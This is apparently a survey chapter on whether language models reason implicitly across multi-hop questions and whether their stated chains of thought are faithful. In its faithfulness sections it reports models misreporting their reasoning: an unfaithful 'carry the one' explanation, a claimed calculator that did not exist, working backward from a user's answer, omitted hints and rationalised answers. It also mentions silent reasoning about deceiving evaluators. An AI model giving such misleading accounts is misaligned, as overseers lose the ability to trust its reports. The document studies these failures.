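Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97 per cent of questions about single facts and about 1 per cent of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding training sentences that combined facts about some of the people raised the two-hop score for those people to as much as 76 per cent. The score stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for people who had only separate biographies. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

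They also conclude that a model can reason implicitly about people only if they appeared in combined contexts during training. That seems too strong, because Nadia Hassan-Virtanen had never appeared in such a context. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on an artificial world, giving it every individual fact but only some of the combinations. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, even when the first fact had never been part of a combination. It always failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

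They argue that learning a single fact teaches only the lower layers to look it up. To learn that Hay was born in Showing, a network can find "Showing" in its lower layers and use its upper layers to turn the result into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers have to find Hay first, so the second lookup must happen in the upper layers, which have not learned to do it. When Zhang and colleagues used a looped transformer, the lower layers could do the second lookup on the second pass, and the network generalised to every kind of two-hop question.

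This fits the results of Balesni and colleagues well. Ordinary text mentions Scala's creator in many contexts, so a model has probably used that fact as a second step before, but it has never used an invented spouse's birthplace that way. The match is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a small network, using symbols instead of sentences.

Models can also have trouble with multi-step questions when the first fact in the chain is newly learned. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan. The models stated the new fact correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. But when asked to name the head of state of that person's country, they often gave the old country's head of state or just replied "Japan". They answered about 30 per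 cent of such questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for the same chains with the original facts.

Shi then changed the training so that the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person produced nearly the same internal state as the word "Japan" does in an ordinary sentence. Scores rose to between 62 and 71 per cent. The models could already take the second step, but ordinary fine-tuning had stored the new fact in a form the second step could not use. A chatbot fine-tuned on a change in the law could therefore recite the new rule and still answer follow-up questions based on the old one.

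### Chains of three and four facts

By January 2026 some models had improved a lot. Ryan Greenblatt built a test from facts that models can already recall, most of them linked by numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question is what the state flower is of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

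Greenblatt chose combinations that texts are unlikely to mention, and ensured that always giving the most common answer would score under 5 per cent. He left out phrases like "the 17th US president", which is so familiar as a label for Andrew Johnson that it hardly counts as a separate step. To check that Claude Opus 4.5 could recall the facts, he tested it on single facts, where it scored 99.7 per cent, and on the full chains with written reasoning, where it scored 96.8 per cent.

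With no written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions. GPT-4 scored 9.7 and 3.9 per cent, and its three-hop score is no better than guessing could achieve. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The links are mostly numbers, like the years on which GPT-4o did badly in the test by Yang and colleagues, so Gemini's score suggests progress on the harder kind of bridge.

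Gemini's results also hint at a limit on how many hops it can chain together. If it made each additional link correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would correctly answer 36 per cent of three-hop questions, which have two such links. That is close to the 34 per cent Greenblatt measured. But it would also correctly answer about 22 per cent of four-hop questions, well above what he found. The comparison is rough because the longer questions use a different mix of facts.

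Greenblatt's results come with several caveats. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so he supplied the opening of its answer, capped the length at 20 tokens and marked a response wrong if it came with any reasoning. He estimated a little under a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores. The questions come from a small number of templates, and the scores depend on which facts are used. On a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 per cent on two-hop questions, while Gemini fell from 60 to 53. Newer models did not always do better, as Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

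Greenblatt also found that multi-hop questions are much easier when the model doesn't have to recall the facts. When he put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem and the tables several times, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Gemini scored 60 and 34 per cent when Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300, which have nothing to do with the problem, between the question and the answer. Without them, it scored 46 and 18 per cent. Researchers call such padding filler tokens. Each one gives the network another set of vectors, which can incorporate information from the question and from earlier filler. Information still moves only upwards through the layers, so filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't increase the maximum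 number of sequential steps.

Pfau and colleagues noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well with and without filler tokens. They left open whether larger models might learn to use them. Their own small transformers did learn, but only after training designed for the purpose.

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler tokens raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition maths from 45 to 51 per cent when the model answered without written steps. Repeating the problem several times also helped. The score stayed between 50 and 51 per cent when Greenblatt removed the sentence explaining the filler, and when he described the filler as a distraction. This suggests that filler does not help merely by signalling that the question is serious.

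*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs in the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi's from 18 to 36 per cent. On adding two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek's score rose only from 21 to 24 per cent. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses filler for computation, because a token's vectors can draw only on the text before it. When DeepSeek got a sum wrong, readings from inside the network usually showed both numbers but not their total, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

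Filler can also change scores for reasons other than extra computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports tests of 17 kinds of filler on the open model Qwen3-235B. In one multiplication test with ten worked examples in the prompt, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while lists of animals or fruits cut it almost to zero. Some fillers seem to change how the model interprets the task. Even with the helpful fillers, the model performed well below its level with a chain of thought.

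### Longer chains

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can answer questions with longer chains of steps than earlier models could when none of them use reasoning tokens. One set of questions compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, under this condition. Each question involves a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions differ only in how they identify the capital.

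| How the question identifies the capital | Steps to the element | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the table shows how reliably the models answer these four questions, not such chains in general. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could also name the inventor without working out the geography. But Astra's score falls as the question gets longer, which would not happen if it always took this shortcut.

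Astra also does better when the chain requires no remembered facts. In one test, a model reads a list of successive changes to a few variables and must give the final value of one. The list length at which Astra's success rate falls to half is about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. This is surprising if, as OpenAI has stated, Astra's computation is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. Looping could be part of the reason, since a second pass through the same layers gives the model another chance to look up a fact, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers said they had limited how far the model loops, and nobody outside the company can test Astra without the loop.

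The evidence that models can combine two facts without writing the step is therefore strong, and for the best models it extends to three or more. Neither the tests nor the upper bounds from Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how much further implicit reasoning can go, the latter because nobody knows how many elementary operations a model uses for one step of an argument. Trivia chains may also be a poor guide to other kinds of reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that in the cases that worry safety researchers, such as a model working out how to deceive its evaluators, the relevant facts may be in the prompt or closely linked in the model's memory. Implicit reasoning could then go further than trivia tests suggest. But Astra failed in all 20 attempts to decode a short message in an unfamiliar cipher when it could not write anything down.

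## Evidence from inside the model

Behavioural tests such as two-hop questions provide evidence of implicit reasoning by ruling out other ways a model could have reached its answer. Researchers who can see a model's internal numbers can also look for the intermediate step. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they can check whether anything in the network represents Texas, and then whether the answer depends on it.

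### Reading a step and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, including the vector for each token at each layer. Researchers can read them with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a vector. For example, they could record a model's vectors on a thousand sums like 4 + 17 − 6, train a probe to predict the intermediate result (here 21), and test the probe on new sums. If the probe does well, the vectors carry information about the intermediate result.

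But the model may not use that information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. A model that links Dallas directly to Austin could still represent Texas, because text about Dallas often later mentions the state. A probe would then find Texas even though the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

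Researchers can test whether a model used an intermediate step by changing that step during the forward pass and checking the answer. For example, a model might reach "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas. If researchers suppress the activations that represent Texas and the model answers wrongly, the change may simply have damaged the network. Replacing Texas with California is a better test because a model that uses the state should then answer "Sacramento", which random damage would be very unlikely to produce. If the model outputs "Sacramento", its later layers must be able to take the state as an input. The model may still have had another route to "Austin" that the replacement overrode.

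### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers first needed to find the activations that represent Texas. Individual neurons are hard to interpret, so they trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features". Many of these features match a recognisable concept, such as Texas, and few are active on any one input.

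Software then estimated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. This method, circuit tracing, produces a diagram of the steps Claude may have taken. The substitute model does not match Claude exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues treated each diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in Claude itself.

Claude completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The team also found a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route, so a model can use both at once. Three interventions supported the two-step route:

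- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital. Claude now named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital.
- Replacing the Texas features with California features, which the team found by asking the same question about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

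Replacements that put in a place other than a US state had to be applied more strongly than the others to change the answer.

In another case, the prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to pick one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the features for pregnancy, and to a lesser extent those for blood pressure, activated features for it. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active.

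When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for other preeclampsia symptoms switched off, and Claude's top answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Claude had therefore used preeclampsia as a hypothesis before stating it. In its original response, Claude then correctly named preeclampsia as the reason for its question.

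These cases show that a commercial model sometimes uses an unstated step, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published cases where it worked. The preeclampsia case is also a textbook one. In a less clear case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, but the team could not tell whether Claude had compared the two conditions.

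When Claude writes a poem, it often represents a rhyme word before it starts the line that will end with it. In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers replaced the planned word inside the model with "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the new word 70 per cent of the time.

### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper way to read activations made larger tests possible. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the words that a model is poised to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a vector in the middle of the network and works out how a tiny change to it would alter the final-layer vectors, both for the same token and for later ones. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian. The team averaged these tables over many positions in a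 thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $t'$ is the same token or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The second formula multiplies a vector by the averaged table and then applies the network's usual last stage, where the matrix $W_U$ scores every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

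A Jacobian from a single text also reflects how the model uses the vector in that text. Averaging over texts keeps only the vector's general tendency to make certain words more likely.

The lens also gives each word its own direction at each layer. To replace one concept with another, the team measures how far a vector points in each of the two words' directions, swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. They tried this on "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

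Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the failed trials, the model may have taken a shortcut, or the direction for a single word may have captured its intermediate step poorly.

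The successes could also be misleading if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer, 8. Exchanging the animals should then take effect at the same depth as exchanging the answers. Instead, it took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal before computing the number of legs.

### Where the step has its effect

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions, usually at most 25 at a time, can account for. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside it.

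To test which part of the activations the reasoning depends on, the team located each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied it. They then split this average into a J-space part, which held 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. On 90 two-hop questions, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when the team also held the J-space part at its original value. So a probe could find an intermediate step in activations that have almost no effect of their own on the answer.

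The lens can also show the intermediate results of a longer calculation. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 70 per cent of the way through the network, 42 slightly later, and 49 only in the final layers. The team confirmed by intervention that each result mattered at those depths.

Claude can also use one representation to answer several kinds of question. When the team swapped its representation of France for that of China, Claude's answers changed to China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic notes that if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. Memorised pairings would not produce this result either. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in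 only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 when applied at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not find the right directions for them.

The name "workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small shared store makes information available to many separate brain processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed the theory, accept that the J-space carries the hidden intermediate values of multi-step reasoning. They note that a transformer lacks the brain's feedback loops, but its successive layers can still perform steps in order, as in the arithmetic example. Whether Claude is conscious is a separate question.

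The J-space seems to hold only a few unrelated ideas at once. About 25 word directions are typically active at the same time, but many belong to the same idea. While reading lists of unrelated words, the model had only about six of them in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Holding a concept in mind also made it somewhat worse at mental arithmetic. A problem that needs many unrelated results at once might therefore overload the J-space, although attention lets the model fetch results from earlier tokens.

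Dehaene and Naccache discussed drafts with Anthropic and suggested some of the experiments, so their commentary is not an independent replication. Outsiders can run the published code on open models but cannot access Claude's activations.

### What a model can do without the J-space

Claude relies on the J-space for only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with a different task each time, and then replaced the language represented in the J-space with another. When they replaced Spanish with French, Claude named French as the language of the passage. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

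The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens's output about equally often in all these tasks, including the one where swapping it had no effect. Anyone who had only read the activations would have wrongly concluded that Claude was using that representation to continue the text.

The team also removed the J-space's main contents. At every token, over a range of layers, they deleted the ten most active word directions, except those for words Claude was likely to say next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 also got worse at analogies, summaries, translation, simple ciphers and sonnets, performing well below an intact Haiku 4.5.

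Other scores barely changed. Claude could still judge whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage, and do as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned through intermediate steps in the J-space.

Claude's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps store some of what the J-space would otherwise hold. If so, a fault in Claude's silent reasoning may do less harm when Claude writes out its steps.

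The team has no way to predict which tasks will need the J-space. Scores on a set of trivia questions fell, even though the team counts one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need it.

The lens also has limits. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, some of its readings make no sense, and it reveals little in the first third of the network. Even a clear reading is just a list of words. It may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how Claude connects them. This makes the lens less useful for finding a model's hypotheses, because a rule such as "spiders have eight legs" is a relation between concepts, which the lens cannot show. Replacing spider with ant gives indirect evidence that Claude applies such a rule, but someone still has to guess the rule and devise the test.

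### Missing steps in arithmetic

Some studies of other models have failed to find the intermediate steps. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, used problems like this one:

E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1. What is A?

The values of E, D, C, B and A are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu generated 2,000 such problems for each test and trained a probe at each layer to predict each value from the vector for the last token of the prompt.

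Yu compared two models that answered without writing out steps. The first, Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, was simply told to answer directly. Other researchers had trained the second, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, to answer this way by gradually removing the written steps from its training examples.

In Qwen, the probes found the starting value and the final answer but hardly any of the values in between, especially in longer problems. In Mistral, they found the intermediate values too, each emerging in later layers than the one before. On five-step problems, Mistral ran out of layers before it reached the end. Yu concluded that Qwen may have relied on experience to guess the answers, while Mistral calculated them step by step.

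Yu also tested both models with the lines in reverse order and with every number divided by ten. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps | Qwen, original | Qwen, reversed | Qwen, divided by ten | Mistral, original | Mistral, reversed | Mistral, divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
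| 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

Mistral worked in implicit steps, but changes that would hardly trouble a person severely lowered its scores, so implicit steps do not guarantee reliability. When the Qwen models that Yu tested wrote out their steps, they got nearly every problem right in every format.

The evidence that Qwen skipped the steps is weaker. Guessing among 20 possible answers would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, so Qwen must have computed something to get 65 per cent of the five-step problems right. It could have computed D while processing the line that defines D, and C while processing the next line. The intermediate values would then be stored at earlier tokens, and Yu probed only the last one. This would also explain why reversing the lines lowered Qwen's accuracy so much, since it could not compute any of the values until it reached E = 8 at the end. Qwen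 could instead have added all the numbers at once, as 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, but that method should work in either order.

To save computing power, Yu used a compressed version of Qwen and averaged its layers in pairs, which may have blurred some of the steps. Yu also made no interventions. Opus 4.5, a newer model with no reported training like Mistral's, did show its intermediate results at the last token, in order. So Yu's warning that models told to answer directly have not really reasoned does not hold in general.

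### Answers that appear before the steps

Even when the steps are present, they may not come in the order of the question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions of two to four hops in two small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. To read a vector, they inserted it into a different prompt that gets the model to describe what the vector stands for. They recorded the earliest layer at which each fact in the chain became readable, both at the last token of the question and at the name the question starts from.

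On two-hop questions, facts became readable inside Llama 3 in the expected order, with the bridge fact appearing at the starting name around layer 5 and the answer at the last token around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the answer was readable at the last token by layer 4 on average, but the first bridge fact did not appear at the starting name until between layers 5 and 6. A model that always finished each hop before starting the next could not produce this pattern.

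Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the whole question triggers likely answers in early layers, somewhat like intuition, and that later layers select one. They interpret shortcuts as cases where the model uses this early signal directly. But an answer that is readable in layer 4 may have no influence on the model's output, for the same reason that Texas may have none.

The team added noise to the activations at different points to test how much each influenced the answer. In GPT-J, the older and weaker model, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing them at the starting name. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the starting name, so the stronger model seems to depend less on early guesses. This may not hold for models many times larger, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it does.

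Their results do not conflict with the interventions on Claude. A model can combine an early guess with a two-step route, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Austin. Valid internal steps also do not have to follow the textbook order. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same model adds 36 and 59 by computing a rough total and the last digit in parallel, although its explanation describes carrying the one.

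### Unstable pathways in a small maths model

The most negative figure comes from *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026). Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered 61 per cent of 500 school maths problems. The researchers attributed only 18.4 per cent of those correct answers to stable, faithful reasoning and the rest to inconsistent pathways.

Those percentages depend on a score the team devised. It combines how similar the activations are across two runs, how closely the number of abrupt changes from layer to layer matches the expected number of reasoning steps, and how the model uses its depth. An answer counts as faithful if it passes thresholds the team chose. Moving the thresholds by 0.05 can raise the share of all responses that pass from 18 to as much as 26 per cent.

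The score also has more serious problems. It counts a change as abrupt if it is in the top quarter for that problem, so a network of this depth will show about seven abrupt changes on every problem, however it reasons. The team found exactly seven, both with and without written steps, and again in a smaller model. This part of the score therefore reflects the expected number of steps and doesn't measure what the model did.

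The stability figures are also hard to interpret, because the team reports a similarity of about 0.96 between runs on the same problem and attributes the variation to differences between problems. Finally, they report two results that cannot both be true of the same data: correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones (0.79 against 0.56), and the score was negatively correlated with correctness.

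Sahoo and colleagues did not look for specific intermediate results, such as the subtotal in a shopping problem, or change one to see whether the answer changed too. Their 81.6 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model got the right answer without reasoning.

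## Whether the reasons a model states are the ones it used

The usual remedy for unstated reasoning is to ask the model for its reasons, as Vervoort and colleagues did when they asked GPT-4 to list its hypotheses. Anyone who knows the subject can then check whether the reasons are valid, meaning that they support the answer. It is harder to check whether they are faithful, meaning that the model used them. Faithfulness hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because a valid proof establishes the theorem however the model found it. It matters more for predicting how the model will handle the next case, which depends on what the model actually does.

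### Carrying the one

When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered "95". The user then asked how it got that, and Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that circuit tracing showed something else. One path through the network estimated the total at about 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

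Claude's explanation is valid, because the schoolbook method does give 95, but it is unfaithful, because Claude used a different method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating them. Someone who believed the explanation would expect mistakes only in sums with a carry, but a bad estimate could also make Claude's answer to 32 + 45 wrong by ten, even though that sum has no carry.

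Claude gave that explanation after its answer. Steps written before the answer are more likely to be faithful, because the model uses them as input. Anthropic's researchers found both faithful and unfaithful examples. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that step and the network computed it. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. In another version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Claude changed its steps to reach the new one. Circuit tracing captures only part of what a network does, so it could have missed a calculation, but it did show Claude working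 backward from the user's answer.

A model can also use a step that is false. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in models' written steps, and some models that had been heading for the right answer then gave a wrong one. If a step says that 7 × 8 is 58 and the final total is 2 too high, the step is probably faithful even though it isn't valid.

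*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculated the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should have been 13. A few lines later, it used 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the mistake. The model must have got 13 in some way that it did not write down.

### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to give a model a reason to choose an answer and see whether it states that reason. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes a 2025 test of this kind by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor had picked option A, a mark beside the intended answers in worked examples, and a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

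If a model picks an answer only when the prompt includes a hint, the hint presumably influenced its choice. In such cases, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

Models can also leave out influences that are not hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers reordered the options in a prompt so that the right one always had the same letter. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' written reasoning was misleading about how they had chosen.

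*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) accepts that models often fail to mention hints in the hint test, but argues that this doesn't make their reasoning unfaithful, because a step-by-step explanation can't be expected to include a model's whole computation. A student who glances at the answer in the back of the book may still work out why it is right, and the working can be genuine even if it doesn't mention the glance. This defence is weaker when the hint points to a wrong answer, since no sound argument leads there. In either case, if the explanation leaves out the Stanford professor, a reader can't tell from it that the model might have picked B if the professor had.

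The test has become harder to use on newer models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than its predecessors did, and in some settings hardly at all. This is an improvement in how the model reaches its answers, but it leaves few cases in which to check whether the model's stated reasons mention a hint it used.

### Asking a question both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding biasing cues to the prompts. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films, then swapped the two things and asked again. The swap reverses the right answer.

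Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers to one pair of questions. When asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, it reasoned that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern, so the answer is "No". It gave this correct answer 198 times out of 200. The same reasoning should have led it to answer "Yes" when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. But it answered "No" 126 times out of 200, arguing in one response that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

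The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model did at least 50 percentage points better on one version than on the other.
- Across all questions of that kind, it leaned towards "Yes" or towards "No" by at least 5 points.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

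The table gives the share of pairs that met all three.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Reasoning models had the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs, but the lowest rate is partly due to noncommittal answers. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one noncommittal answer on 27 per cent of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5 per cent, but its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because it sometimes made up facts to justify a "Yes" or a "No".

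Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as rationalisation, in which the model leans towards an answer and then finds arguments for it. They could partly detect this leaning in the network before the model had written anything. But a change of wording might also lead a model to recall a different fact, such as a wrong date, and reason faithfully from it. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved a change in the facts but not the argument, so faulty recall could explain them. It cannot explain the roughly 18 per cent in which the model kept its facts and changed its argument, as Gemini did with the river. The researchers also estimate that about 2 per cent of their pairs are still ambiguous, so the differences among the models at the bottom of the table may not mean much.

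### Deleting and altering steps

If a model used a step, removing or changing that step should affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting off a chain of thought after each sentence and making the model answer at once. If the answer already matched the final one, the model had probably reached its conclusion before writing the rest. They note that the remaining text may still be faithful, since a model can settle on an answer early and then correctly state why.

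Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to single steps. Their score measures how much a step changes the probability $p$ of the answer that the model reaches at the end of its full chain of thought:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|p_{\text{intact}} - p'_{\text{intact}}| + |p_{\text{altered}} - p'_{\text{altered}}|\,\Big)$$

The subscript shows whether the researchers leave the steps before the tested one intact or slightly change their numbers. The dash marks the probability after they alter the tested step. In every case, they stop the model right after the tested step and ask for its answer.

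Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, so the model barely needed that step. Suppose also that when the earlier steps contain errors, the correct step raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, so the model can use it. The score is the average of the two changes, (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On school competition maths, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by the open model Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its work. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers leading up to a check. The check was correct, but the model did not use it and gave the wrong answer.

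A low score does not prove that the model didn't use a step. The first step of a long calculation may be essential, but a model that has to answer right after it will fail whether the step is right or wrong, so both probabilities, and therefore the score, are near zero. Later steps did score higher on average, as expected if this happens. But when the team deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, accuracy hardly fell, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. So the model could do without much of the text, at least once it had the results in the remaining steps.

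### Training models on the wrong steps

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks it is a mistake to treat the text a model writes before its answer as thought. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that this text helps the model but that readers have no good reason to take its meaning at face value. Training for reasoning models mostly rewards correct final answers, so it does little to make the written steps lead logically to those answers.

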